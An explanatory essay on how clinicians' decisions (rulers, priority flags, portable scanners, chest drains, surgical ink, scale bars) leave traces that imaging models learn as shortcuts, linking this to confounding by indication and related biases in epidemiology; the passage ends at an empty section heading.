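# Confounding by clinical workflow in medical imaging models, and what it teaches about oversight

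## How a clinician's judgement gets into an imaging dataset

Diagnostic imaging models take a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and return a probability that the patient has a disease. Developers usually train them on images from hospital archives, each paired with an answer called the label. A clinician ordered each image because a patient had symptoms and the clinician suspected disease, and several members of staff had acted on that suspicion by the time the image reached the archive. Some of their actions are visible in the image, such as when a dermatologist lays a ruler beside a worrying mole or a radiographer brings a portable scanner to a patient too ill to leave the ward.

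A workflow marker is a trace that a staff decision leaves in an image. Markers correlate with disease because staff do different things for patients they think are sick, so a model can score well by detecting the marker. The marker is then a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the sign of disease the model was meant to detect. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). Epidemiologists encountered the same problem long before deep learning, drew causal diagrams of it and named it confounding by indication, which occurs when the reason for giving a treatment or test is linked to the outcome under study.

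### From symptoms to a training example

Suppose a 78-year-old woman has fallen at home and has pain in one hip. Her doctor examines her and forms a belief about whether the hip is broken. This belief, formed before anyone has seen an image, is called clinical suspicion, and it first affects whether she is imaged at all. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) explains that guidelines recommend a hip X-ray for a middle-aged or elderly patient with acute hip pain and a suspected fracture, and usually an MRI scan if the X-ray is negative but suspicion stays high. A patient whom nobody suspects of having a fracture is not imaged. Other patients are not imaged because they lack access to care, which *“Shortcuts” Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023)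 lists among the sources of sampling bias.

The doctor then fills in a request, which gives the reason for the examination, often includes the suspected diagnosis, and may carry a priority flag. Badgeley's team trained a network to predict whether the order had been marked "priority" from the pixels of a pelvic image alone, and it reached an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Presumably urgent patients go to particular rooms and machines. The team's network also identified the scanner model, with an AUC of 1.00.

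The choice of scanner and room also affects an image's contrast, resolution and printed text. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found that the wards and the emergency department of one New York hospital used portable machines from different makers, which the researchers noticed only when they went through the images by hand. Newer kinds of imaging also carry traces of the device. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, a 2026 study of a technique that combines light and ultrasound, reports that a classifier for artery disease did well only when the test data had the same link between device and disease as the training data.

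Staff also add things to the image. Radiographers place a metal token in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right, and a chest drain shows that somebody has already treated a collapsed lung. In breast ultrasound, the sonographer may mark the edges of a suspicious lump with measurement calipers. The paper introducing *BUSClean*, a program for cleaning such scans, points out that these calipers can show a model the location of the lump it is meant to find.

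Calipers do not always affect a model's predictions, though. *Ultrasound image analysis using deep neural networks*, a 2021 study of ovarian tumours, used images in which about 80% of benign and 80% of malignant tumours had calipers. The model's sensitivity was 88.8% on images with calipers and 89.6% on images without, and its outputs did not differ measurably. A marker is a useful cue only when staff apply it at different rates to patients with and without the disease. These sonographers measured benign and malignant tumours at about the same rate, so the calipers held no information about cancer.

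Next a radiologist reads the image, normally with the request at hand, and writes a report. The clinician's suspicion can influence the wording of that report. Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, reviewed 20 studies of how knowing the clinical history affects readers. In one from 1981, readers found 38% of subtle chest abnormalities when the history was unrelated and 84% when it pointed to the abnormality. All nine false positives in that study were things the history had suggested. In another, six readers of neck MRI scans always described the vertebral arteries when the request included a question about them, and never did otherwise.

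These are mostly small studies (the 1981 one used seven cases), and the review rates their quality as moderate. Two of the sixteen that measured accuracy found no effect, but overall the history made reports more accurate, which is why radiologists want it. However, a report written with the history is not independent of the clinician's judgement, and it may omit a finding that nobody asked about.

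The last step turns the report into a label. Few datasets are small enough for experts to re-read every image, so a program searches the text of the reports instead. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that labelled 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford. It searched the "Impression" section, the radiologist's summary, for 14 observations and marked each as positive, negative, uncertain or, if the report didn't mention it, blank. Pneumonia was on the list "despite being a clinical diagnosis", one that also depends on symptoms and examination. In the training set it had 4,576 positive labels and 15,658 uncertain ones, so what a model learns to call pneumonia depends largely on how its developers treat the uncertain labels.

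Other teams used different rules to turn reports into labels. For the New York X-rays, Zech and colleagues counted a report as positive if the radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the one used for their other two datasets. Badgeley and colleagues counted a report that didn't mention a fracture as negative. The woman's X-ray is now a training example, a grid of pixels with a label of 1 or 0, and the doctor's suspicion may have affected both the pixels and the label.

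### How much a cue is worth

The effect of a marker on a model can be measured through the model's sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged. Both depend on the threshold for flagging a patient. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a random diseased case a higher score than a random healthy one. Plain accuracy is a poor guide when disease is rare. If 3% of patients have a hip fracture, a program that labels every hip intact is 97% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero.

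The pre-test probability is the probability of disease before the result is known. The likelihood ratio of a finding is how many times more often it occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. To combine the two, one converts the probability to odds and multiplies:

post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the likelihood ratio is 6 and the pre-test probability is 3%, the share of fractures among the 23,602 hip X-rays that Badgeley's team collected. The pre-test odds are 0.03/0.97, or 0.031. Multiplying by 6 gives post-test odds of 0.186, which convert to a probability of 0.186/1.186, or 15.7%.

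The same calculation applies if the finding is a priority flag rather than a crack in the bone. Suppose (the figures are invented) that staff flag 60% of patients with fractures and 10% of the rest, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6. Of 1,000 patients, 30 have fractures, and staff flag 18 of them along with 97 of the 970 without fractures. A flagged patient's probability of having a fracture is therefore 18 out of 115, which is again 15.7%. Treated as a test for fracture, the flag has a sensitivity of 60%, a specificity of 90% and an AUC of 0.75, which many people would call a promising first result for an imaging model.

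### How a network learns from the pairs

Most of these models are convolutional neural networks. Such a network passes small filters over an image, and each filter produces a map of where some pattern occurs. Many further layers apply filters to the maps from the layer before, and a final step produces a number between 0 and 1. The numbers inside the filters are the network's parameters, and the network that Zech and colleagues used had 6,963,081 of them. Developers often start with a network already trained on everyday photographs and adjust it to medical images.

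The adjustment works by trial and correction. Irvin and colleagues fed in 16 images at a time. For each image the network gives a probability p, and a formula called the loss compares it with the label:

loss = −log p if the label is positive, −log(1 − p) if it is negative

For a patient labelled positive, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. For each batch, the training program computes which direction of change in each parameter would lower the average loss, then moves the parameter slightly in that direction. Training ends when, after some passes through the data, the loss on images held back for checking stops falling.

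The formula contains no term for bone or lung. For the 1,000 patients, a network that has learned only how common fractures are will predict 3% for everyone, at an average loss of 0.135. If it then learns to recognise the flag from its traces in the image, and nothing else, it can predict 15.7% for flagged patients and 1.4% for the others, which lowers the average loss to 0.113. That drop counts exactly as much as an equal drop from learning to detect fracture lines. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that training clinical prediction models to minimise average error does not distinguish clues to the patient's state from existing clinical judgement.

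A network often learns both the marker and the fracture to some degree, but it tends to learn the marker first. This is because networks have what *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes as a "simplicity bias", or preference for the path of least resistance. A scanner's style is spread over the whole image, while a fracture may be a faint line a few pixels wide. Developers often make this worse by shrinking X-rays to around 224 by 224 pixels to fit a ready-made network, which can erase the faint line and leave the style intact.

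The usual check, an internal test on held-back images from the same hospitals, does not catch this. The same staff with the same habits produced those images, so the marker predicts the label there too. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network classified new images with the same layout very well, but did no better than chance once the positions changed, because it had learned position and ignored shape.

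Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, built a medical version from real chest X-rays with their original disease labels. They selected images so that every enlarged heart came from a front-to-back (AP) exposure, the view typical of patients who cannot stand, and every normal heart came from a back-to-front (PA) exposure. The network was 97.9% accurate on held-back images that kept this pattern and about 40% accurate on images that reversed it. A network that used only the view should have scored close to zero on the reversed images, so this one had probably also learned something about hearts. No archive has a link this perfect, and the experiment shows that this failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

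An external test uses images from hospitals that did not supply the training data, so it can expose a shortcut peculiar to one hospital, such as the shape of its metal tokens. It is much less likely to expose shortcuts that come from habits hospitals share. If doctors everywhere drain collapsed lungs, a model that detects the drains rather than the collapse will pass in every hospital. Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that such a model may generalise well and still be of little clinical use.

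### Disease, patient and process

Badgeley and colleagues divided what a network might learn from a hip X-ray into three categories, which are useful for other kinds of imaging too. The first is signs of the disease, here the fracture itself. The second is facts about the patient, such as age, sex and body mass, which have a real connection with fracture but which the doctor already knows. The third is facts about the care process, such as the department, the scanner and the priority of the order, which predict fracture only while staff keep sorting patients as they did when the data were collected.

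Written health records give some idea of how much information about a patient the care process can carry, because they record what staff did separately from what they measured. *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 272 types of laboratory test at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of them, whether the test was ordered, regardless of its result, was associated with the patient's odds of surviving three years. The timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did in 118 of the 174 tests for which the study compared them.

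*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions using only demographic, admission and billing data, with no test results or vital signs. The AUC for predicting death in hospital was 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used the full record. The two models used data from different hospitals, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the physiological data added fairly little. The paper describes such models as "looking over clinician's shoulders".

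Some models depend on clinicians' judgement much more than others. Yang and colleagues cite an early version of a widely used sepsis alarm, which had an AUC of 0.62 over all predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When the evaluators dropped predictions made after the first evidence that staff were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, no better than chance. In a similar but not identical test, an updated version's AUC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Dropping predictions also changes the mix of patients, so neither difference isolates what the clinicians contributed.

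With health records, a researcher can at least delete the column of clinicians' orders. In an image, the same pixels that show a fracture also carry traces of the scanner used, which can reflect what the clinician already suspected. It is therefore harder to tell how much of a model's accuracy comes from the clinician's earlier judgement.

Suppose the doctor of the woman with the painful hip has marked her order as priority, and that patients so marked have a 15.7% chance of a fracture, as in the invented figures. The model detects only the traces of that flag and reports a raised risk. If the doctor treats the report as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6, the odds rise from 0.186 to 1.11 and the probability to 53%. The true probability is still 15.7%, because the doctor has counted the same suspicion twice. Badgeley and colleagues describe the uncertainty about whether a prediction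 is "new evidence or redundant information". They add that a model can benefit from patient and process facts if no doctor combines its output with other knowledge. Even then, the model depends on someone having suspected a fracture before it runs.

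## Confounding by indication before deep learning

Epidemiologists first encountered this dependence on clinical judgement in studies of drugs. An indication is a reason for giving a treatment. *Confounding and indication for treatment in evaluation of drug treatment for hypertension* describes how a sensible doctor usually prescribes a drug only to patients who need it, and treats the neediest first. Comparing treated with untreated patients therefore means comparing sicker people with healthier ones.

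In 1983 the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen argued that studies of a treatment's intended effects need random allocation for this reason. Side effects are often easier to study from ordinary records, because a doctor prescribing a contraceptive pill, for example, does not usually choose patients by their risk of a blood clot. According to *Assessment and control for confounding by indication in observational studies* (1999), confounding by indication may arise when a drug "serves as a marker for a clinical characteristic or medical condition" that triggers the treatment and also raises the risk of the outcome. Salas, Hofman and Stricker documented in 1999 how the term's meaning varied between authors, and some writers apply it to confounding of any kind. The narrow sense is the useful one for imaging, since a dermatologist places a ruler beside a mole because that particular mole is worrying.

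### A useful drug that looks harmful

In an invented example, 1,000 patients have severe heart failure and 1,000 have mild heart failure. A drug cuts the risk of dying within a year by a quarter in both groups, from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 8% to 6% in mild ones. Doctors prescribe it to 800 of the patients with severe heart failure and 200 of those with mild heart failure.

| Patients | Took the drug | Did not take it |
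|---|---|---|
| Severe | 240 of 800 died (30%) | 80 of 200 died (40%) |
| Mild | 12 of 200 died (6%) | 64 of 800 died (8%) |
| All | 252 of 1,000 died (25.2%) | 144 of 1,000 died (14.4%) |

In the bottom row, the drug appears to increase the risk of death, with a risk ratio of 25.2/14.4, or 1.75. In each of the other rows, the ratio is 0.75. To recover the true effect, a researcher can weight each group's death rate by that group's share of all patients. If everyone took the drug, 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 6% = 18% would die, compared with 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 8% = 24% if nobody did. The risk ratio is then 18/24, or 0.75, the same as within each group.

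Controlling for severity works only if the records show who was severely ill. As Catalog of Bias' *Confounding by indication* points out, nobody can control for unknown confounders, and doctors leave much of what they notice about a patient out of the record.

*Making inferences on treatment effects from real world data* (Freemantle, Marston and colleagues, 2013) describes confounding by indication in a study of spironolactone, a heart failure drug. A randomised trial had found a hazard ratio of 0.70, meaning treated patients died at 70% of the rate of the others, and two trials of a related drug had similar results. The researchers tried to reproduce the result from general practice records. They calculated a propensity score, a statistical estimate of how likely each patient was to receive the drug based on their record, and used it to create closely matched treated and untreated groups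 (n = 4,412). About 80% of the treated patients were alive after a year, much as in the trial. However, they seemed to die at a substantially higher rate than their untreated matches, and the estimate was 6.4 standard errors from the trial's.

Their explanation is that prescribers had judged the severity of the heart failure in ways the records did not capture, so the untreated matches were healthier than their records suggested. The error was worst among patients with low scores, who were unlikely to get the drug. This fits the explanation, because a doctor who prescribes the drug to a patient with a low score has probably seen something missing from the records.

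The same kind of analysis had worked for statins in an earlier study, which built its score from 39 candidate variables and got results for heart attacks and strokes close to those of randomised trials. Freemantle and colleagues suggest that this was because doctors tend to prescribe statins using a formula for long-term risk, and much less in response to how ill the patient seems. The reasons for a decision made by formula can be found in the patient's record. Decisions to use a ruler or order a portable scan depend mostly on the clinician's impression of the patient, which is harder to recover from the record.

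Digoxin, an old heart drug, offers a rare chance to separate what a prescription indicates about a patient from what the drug does. *Digoxin–mortality*, a 2019 reanalysis of a large randomised trial, examined patients who had taken digoxin before they joined. They fared worse than the other participants even when given a placebo, with a hazard ratio of 1.24. The randomised comparison had found that digoxin had no effect on mortality and reduced hospital admissions for heart failure. The reanalysis concludes that a digoxin prescription indicates severe disease, and that statistical adjustment could not fully account for this even in a trial that had described its patients well.

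In a newer trial, described in the American College of Cardiology's *DIGIT-HF Analysis and DECISION Analysis* (2026), patients with chronic heart failure deteriorated after a blinded withdrawal of long-term, low-dose digoxin. Earlier users assigned to placebo in the older trial had also stopped taking digoxin, which may have caused some of their extra risk. The 1.24 figure may therefore overstate how much the prescription alone indicated about a patient's risk.

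### Related biases in studies of diagnostic tests

Clinicians' decisions can distort estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy as well as estimates of a treatment's effect. Four biases in diagnostic studies closely resemble confounding by indication.

Verification bias arises when the result of one test influences who gets the definitive test. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) gives an example from dermatology. Doctors refer patients for biopsy only if the magnified view of the skin raises suspicion, so a set of images with biopsy labels does not represent pigmented moles in general.

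An invented example shows the size of the distortion. Of 1,000 moles, 100 are melanomas, and an examination flags 80 of the melanomas and 90 of the 900 harmless moles. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. Dermatologists biopsy all 170 flagged moles but only a tenth of the rest, which adds 2 of the 20 missed melanomas and 81 of the 810 unflagged harmless moles. A researcher who has only the biopsies sees 82 melanomas, 80 of them flagged, and 171 harmless moles, 81 of them unflagged. The apparent sensitivity is therefore 97.6% and the apparent specificity 47.4%.

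Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. In this example, it counts each biopsied but unflagged mole ten times, which recovers the original 80% and 90%. The correction assumes that those moles are a representative sample of all the unflagged ones. If the dermatologists had picked moles that bothered them for some unrecorded reason, the correction would give a wrong answer, and the error would not be detectable from the data. The same problem arises with selective labels, where the outcome is known only for the cases somebody chose to investigate.

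Spectrum bias comes from the mix of patients in a study, so it can occur even if every patient gets the definitive test. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described it in 1978, when they asked why so many diagnostic tests had looked promising at first but later proved worthless. Suppose a test detects 95% of displaced hip fractures and 60% of hairline ones. The same test will have a sensitivity of 91.5% in a study where nine in ten fractures are displaced, but 77.5% in a clinic where half are hairline.

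Researchers can cause this unintentionally by requiring complete records. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services and compared them by the class that anaesthetists assign for general health. Patients in class 4, who have severe, life-threatening illness, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. A study that includes only patients with plenty of data will therefore include mostly sick ones.

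Incorporation bias arises when the test under study is part of the evidence for the final diagnosis against which researchers judge it, so the two agree partly by construction. A chest X-ray model trained and tested on labels from radiologists' reports comes close to the textbook case, because the radiologist wrote the report after looking at the same X-ray. Castro and colleagues add that the radiologist may also have relied on blood tests or other results, perhaps more heavily than on the image. The clinician's request also influences the report, so a trace of the clinician's suspicion can predict a pneumonia label in a patient who has no pneumonia. A larger or more representative sample would not remove this bias.

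Protopathic bias occurs when early symptoms of an undiagnosed disease prompt a treatment, which then appears to cause the disease. For example, someone with an undetected tumour takes painkillers for a backache, and the records show painkillers first and cancer second. In confounding by indication, the reason for treatment is usually a separate condition or a degree of severity, whereas in protopathic bias it is an early stage of the outcome itself. A similar problem arises when a model predicts a disease that clinicians already suspect. The early sepsis alarm did no better than chance once evaluators dropped its later predictions, so much of its accuracy had apparently come from patients whom staff were already preparing to treat.

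### The hour of a blood test

Before most of the work on images, two studies of patient records showed how strongly a predictive model can depend on clinicians' decisions. In one, Agniel and colleagues examined laboratory tests for all 669,452 eligible patients seen at two Boston hospitals over a year in 2005 and 2006. They found that the timing of a test order often predicted survival better than the test result.

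For each type of test, the researchers picked one result per patient at random and looked up the patient's previous test of the same type, if there was one. They then built two simple models to predict whether the patient would be alive three years later. Both models used age, sex and race. One also used the test's value and whether the laboratory had flagged it as high or low, while the other used the hour and weekday of the order and the time since the previous test.

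Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am were less likely to be alive three years later than patients with an abnormal count at 4 pm. The survival rate was 85.4% for normal counts at 4 am, compared with 93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high counts at 4 pm. The researchers attribute this to doctors generally seeing only sick patients in the middle of the night. Similarly, patients with a normal count less than a day after their last test had a survival rate of 78.9%, compared with 97.4% for a low count and 95.3% for a high count after a gap of at least a year. However, for 22 of the 272 types of test, including cholesterol tests typical of routine check-ups, patients who had the test were more likely to survive than those who did not.

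Much of the advantage of timing came from the gap between tests, which is perhaps the most direct record of how worried a doctor is. When the models used only one test per patient, and so had no gap to use, the best single predictor was the value or the flag for 126 types of test and the hour or weekday for 118. When they used two tests, a timing variable was best for 130 types and a result for only 68.

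The models were deliberately crude, and some of the effect of the hour may be biological, since certain laboratory values rise and fall over the day. Whether the patient was in hospital or an outpatient explained only part of the link with survival. Agniel and colleagues argue that a 4 am order "captures the physician's experience, intuition, and assessment", which records seldom contain in any other form. They also warn that a model that uses this information might be useful only at the two hospitals that supplied it, because ordering habits differ elsewhere. The problem persists in recent work. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) lists the "indication bias" of tests ordered on suspicion among its four main sources of bias.

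### The asthma rule

The other precursor began in the mid-1990s, when a large American project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk to hospital and treat the others at home. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe the project and reanalyse one of its datasets, in which 10.86% of the 14,199 patients died.

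One program in the project learned readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but asthmatic patients did die less often, because hospitals usually admitted them straight to intensive care. A program that used the rule to decide who could stay at home would have denied these patients the care that lowered their risk.

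The most accurate model in the project was a neural network. On one dataset its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. On the dataset that Caruana and colleagues reanalysed, the gap was only about 0.02. The team decided not to try the network on patients. It had surely learned the asthma pattern too, and they could have dealt with that, but they could not find out what else it had learned.

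Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a model that calculates total risk by adding a separate curve for each feature and ten curves for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, and people could inspect every curve. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, two patterns that the original project had missed.

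The curves also reflected testing decisions. The dataset recorded a blood urea level of zero when staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal, and the model assigned these patients a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors usually did not order the test for patients who appeared healthy. The dataset also recorded a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients.

The asthma pattern is well supported, but the evidence for its cause is weaker than most retellings suggest. None of the 46 features recorded what treatment a patient received. In a later account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) reports that doctors said such patients had "probably" gone directly to hospital or intensive care. The doctors also thought that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier. If intensive treatment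 saved these patients, sending them home would be dangerous. If many of them survived because they arrived at an early stage of the illness, their risk on arrival may really have been somewhat lower. The published analyses do not separate the two explanations, but it is safer to assume the first.

An expert can set the asthma curve in a readable model to zero or redraw it. Caruana warns against simply deleting the variable from the data, and recommends keeping it in a model that people can understand and edit. A convolutional network for X-rays has no separate term for asthma or for the scanner that an expert could edit in this way.

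### Causal diagrams for four markers

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Castro and colleagues explain the basic shapes with skin cancer. Sunlight damages skin cells and the damage leads to cancer, so the damage is a mediator, a step between cause and effect. Sunlight also raises vitamin D, so sunlight is a confounder of vitamin D and cell damage, which go together although neither causes the other. Genetic predisposition also causes cell damage, which makes the damage a collider, a common effect of two causes. Sunlight and predisposition may be unrelated in the whole population but become related among people selected for damaged skin.

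The causal direction between image and label also matters. To determine it, Castro and colleagues ask whether the label would have been different if somebody had digitally edited the image beforehand. Editing the image would not change a biopsy result, so in that case the disease causes the image. It might well change a dermatologist's grade of "suspicious" made by eye, so there the image causes the label. Labels from written reports are harder to classify because the radiologist may have used information besides the image.

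Castro and colleagues do not discuss rulers or drains, but the same method extends to them. For a ruler beside a mole, the main chain is:

melanoma → appearance of the mole → suspicion → ruler → image

Suspicion has other causes, such as a family history of melanoma or a cautious dermatologist. It also leads to biopsy, without which the mole would have no definitive label. Suspicion is therefore a cause of both the ruler's presence and the label's existence.

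A portable chest X-ray follows from severity:

pneumonia → severe illness → portable scan → image

A portable scan predicts pneumonia partly because pneumonia can make patients too ill to go to the X-ray department, and partly because other illnesses can lead to both a portable scan and pneumonia. A stroke, for example, can leave a patient too ill to go to the department and also make pneumonia more likely.

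With a chest drain the route passes through treatment:

collapsed lung → diagnosis → drain → image

A chest drain in an image is good evidence that the patient has or recently had a collapsed lung, but it doesn't help anyone find one. Unless staff placed the drain for another condition, such as fluid around the lung, they had already diagnosed the collapse when the image was taken.

Hospital site has a different shape, with arrows leading out of it in several directions:

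hospital → scanner and settings → image
hospital → referral pattern → share of patients with the disease
hospital → reporting and labelling habits → label

A model can recognise the hospital from the style of the image, then use the hospital to guess the label. Castro and colleagues describe a similar case, an imagined prostate cancer model trained on sharp research scans of mostly younger men and then used in clinics with weaker scanners on patients of other ages. Because both the scanner and the population differ, the model may have learned that image quality predicts cancer. Castro and colleagues treat differences in labelling between centres as a separate problem. They see no clear solution to it without assumptions about how the labels changed, other than recalibrating or redoing some of the labels.

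All four diagrams also need an arrow into the archive, because someone decided to image each patient. This selection can create or reverse associations. In the hip X-rays that Badgeley and colleagues collected, patients with fractures were more likely than those without fractures to report a recent fall but less likely to report pain. A plausible reason is that many people without fractures were X-rayed because of long-standing pain, though staff may also have recorded pain less carefully when a fracture was obvious.

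### How far the analogy holds

In the usual epidemiological definition, a confounder must be a risk factor for the outcome and be associated with the exposure, but it must not be a step between the two or a consequence of the outcome. A chest drain does not meet this definition, because it is a consequence of the disease that the model is meant to detect. Neither does a ruler, insofar as it is there because of how a melanoma looks. Hospital site comes much closer to meeting the definition. A portable scan is a mixed case, because its use partly reflects the effects of pneumonia and partly reflects other illness. Badgeley and colleagues more loosely define a confounding variable as anything associated with both an explanatory variable and an outcome. Their definition covers all four markers but does not distinguish between them.

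The differences affect the remedy. Giving every hospital in the test set the same share of diseased patients removes a distortion. Matching on drains may also leave the test set with a different stage of the illness from the one the model will be used on, because patients with drains have already been diagnosed and treated.

A more basic objection to the analogy is that a diagnostic model estimates only how probable the disease is, given the pixels. Confounding makes a drug study wrong about what would happen if doctors gave the drug, but a diagnostic model estimates no treatment effect for a confounder to distort, and a drain is good evidence of a collapsed lung. Caruana accepts this kind of reasoning for the asthma rule. An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should keep the rule because it makes the forecast more accurate, and only someone deciding whom to admit has to remove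 it.

The objection is right about the word, but it assumes that patients will still be sorted in the same way when the model is used. A marker's likelihood ratio depends on how staff use the marker. Suppose dermatologists use rulers as selectively as the hospital staff used the priority flag in the invented hip example, and 3% of moles are melanomas. A model that detects only the ruler will then correctly report a 15.7% chance of melanoma for a mole with a ruler and 1.4% for a mole without one.

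If the clinic then decides to photograph every mole with a ruler, the ruler no longer helps identify melanomas, but the unchanged model still gives everyone a 15.7% risk. If people use the same model at home, where nobody lays down a ruler, it gives everyone a 1.4% risk. The melanoma rate is still 3% in both cases, so the home estimate is less than half the true risk, and each person with a melanoma gets a reassuring answer.

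Signs of disease are not perfectly stable either. As the hip example for spectrum bias showed, a test's sensitivity depends on how many of the fractures are hairline cracks. But a fracture looks the same whether or not a doctor suspected it, whereas a ruler or drain is there only if someone has already acted. This dependence on a decision rule is the part of confounding by indication that carries over to diagnostic models. It matters most when developers want a model to work earlier than the clinician did, such as by finding a collapsed lung before anyone has treated it, because the decision that produces the marker has not yet been made.

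## Rulers, ink and scale bars in skin images, 2017 to 2026

The ruler beside a mole is probably the best-known workflow marker, and the story about it comes from one paragraph of a letter to a medical journal. In January 2017 a Stanford team published a network in *Nature* that classified photographs of skin lesions about as well as dermatologists. According to *Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Is Nearly as Good as Your Dermatologist* (Mukherjee, 2017), its image database held 130,000 pictures. The letter, *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), was published in October 2018 and responded to two other letters about the promise and pitfalls of such tools. Three of its five authors, Kuprel, Novoa and Ko, had also worked on the 2017 network.

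### What the letter reported

The paragraph discusses the lack of standards in skin photography and lists camera angles, blur, lighting, pen marks and rulers as variations that developers must prepare a network for. As an example, the group describes its own work, in which "the algorithm appeared more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant". Their explanation was that images with rulers were more often malignant in their dataset, so the algorithm had inadvertently learned the connection.

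They did not report in that paragraph how many images had rulers, how much more often those lesions were cancers, how far a ruler moved the score, or whether anyone compared the same lesion with and without one. They wrote only of "our work" and "the algorithm", so it is a reasonable guess that they meant the 2017 network. The observation is credible because they had the model and the data in front of them, but it is an informal remark rather than a measurement.

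Later versions of the story make much stronger claims. Alex (2023) came across it in several places and traced it back to the letter. *AI and the ruler* quotes one version in which a saliency analysis found that a ruler was the most influential thing in a picture. (A saliency map colours each pixel by how much it affects the model's output.) The ruler paragraph mentions no such analysis. A doctor's blog post, *Ruler* (2024), describes the network as a "ruler detector" that reports cancer whenever a picture contains a ruler. Cancerworld's *Artificial intelligence for skin cancer diagnosis from science fiction to reality* stays closer to the source, and presents the letter's sentences as a statement by Justin Ko.

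If a network responded only to rulers, its AUC would be the average of the share of cancers with a ruler and the share of harmless lesions without one. To reach 0.90, it would need very lopsided data, with rulers beside, say, 90% of the cancers and only 10% of the harmless lesions. In an audit of five other dermatology classifiers, researchers used a generative model to alter pictures until each classifier changed its answer, and two dermatologists then described what had changed. According to Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), the classifiers used many features that dermatologists use, such as irregular dark pigment, along with doubtful ones, such as the amount of hair on the surrounding skin.

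### The same lesions with and without marks

*Association between surgical skin markings in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, published a year later, in 2019, reported the measurement for ink that the letter lacked. Surgeons and dermatologists often draw on the skin with a violet pen to show where to cut. Julia Winkler and colleagues at Heidelberg tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a classifier already on the market, on dermoscopic images, which clinicians take through a magnifying instrument held against the skin. The 130 lesions comprised 23 melanomas and 107 nevi, or ordinary moles. The classifier scored each lesion without ink, with ink, and with the ink cropped out of the picture.

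| Images of the 130 lesions | Mean score for moles | Moles wrongly flagged | Specificity | Melanomas flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 0.16 | 17 of 107 | 84.1% | 22 of 23 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 0.54 | 58 of 107 | 45.8% | 23 of 23 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 0.03 | 3 of 107 | 97.2% | 23 of 23 | 0.993 |

Ink therefore caused 41 more false alarms among 107 harmless moles. The lesions were the same in each condition, so differences between patients cannot explain the result, which makes this much better evidence than that in the ruler paragraph. Oddly, the model did better on cropped images than on images that had never had ink. Cropping may have removed other distractions at the edge, or it may have made the lesion larger in the frame.

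The Heidelberg group then tested scale bars, the small printed rulers that some instruments add to a picture. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally laid bars from different manufacturers over images of 130 lesions, again 107 moles and 23 melanomas. With no bar, the same product had a specificity of 87.9%, or 13 false alarms. Four of the six bars cut specificity to between 43.9% and 0%, where 0% means the product flagged every mole. None of the bars significantly changed sensitivity.

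The effect on AUC was less uniform. It was 0.953 without a bar, and only two of the bars lowered it significantly, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520, which is barely better than guessing. The other two harmful bars seem to have raised the scores of moles and melanomas together. The melanomas still mostly scored higher than the moles, but many moles crossed the threshold for an alarm. A clinic whose instrument printed the same bar on every picture could in principle correct this by raising the threshold, but that would not work where only some pictures have a bar. With only 23 melanomas, the study could have missed a modest fall in AUC. Winkler and colleagues recommend leaving scale bars out of images meant for such a classifier unless its developers have taken specific countermeasures.

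### Why a mark might raise the score

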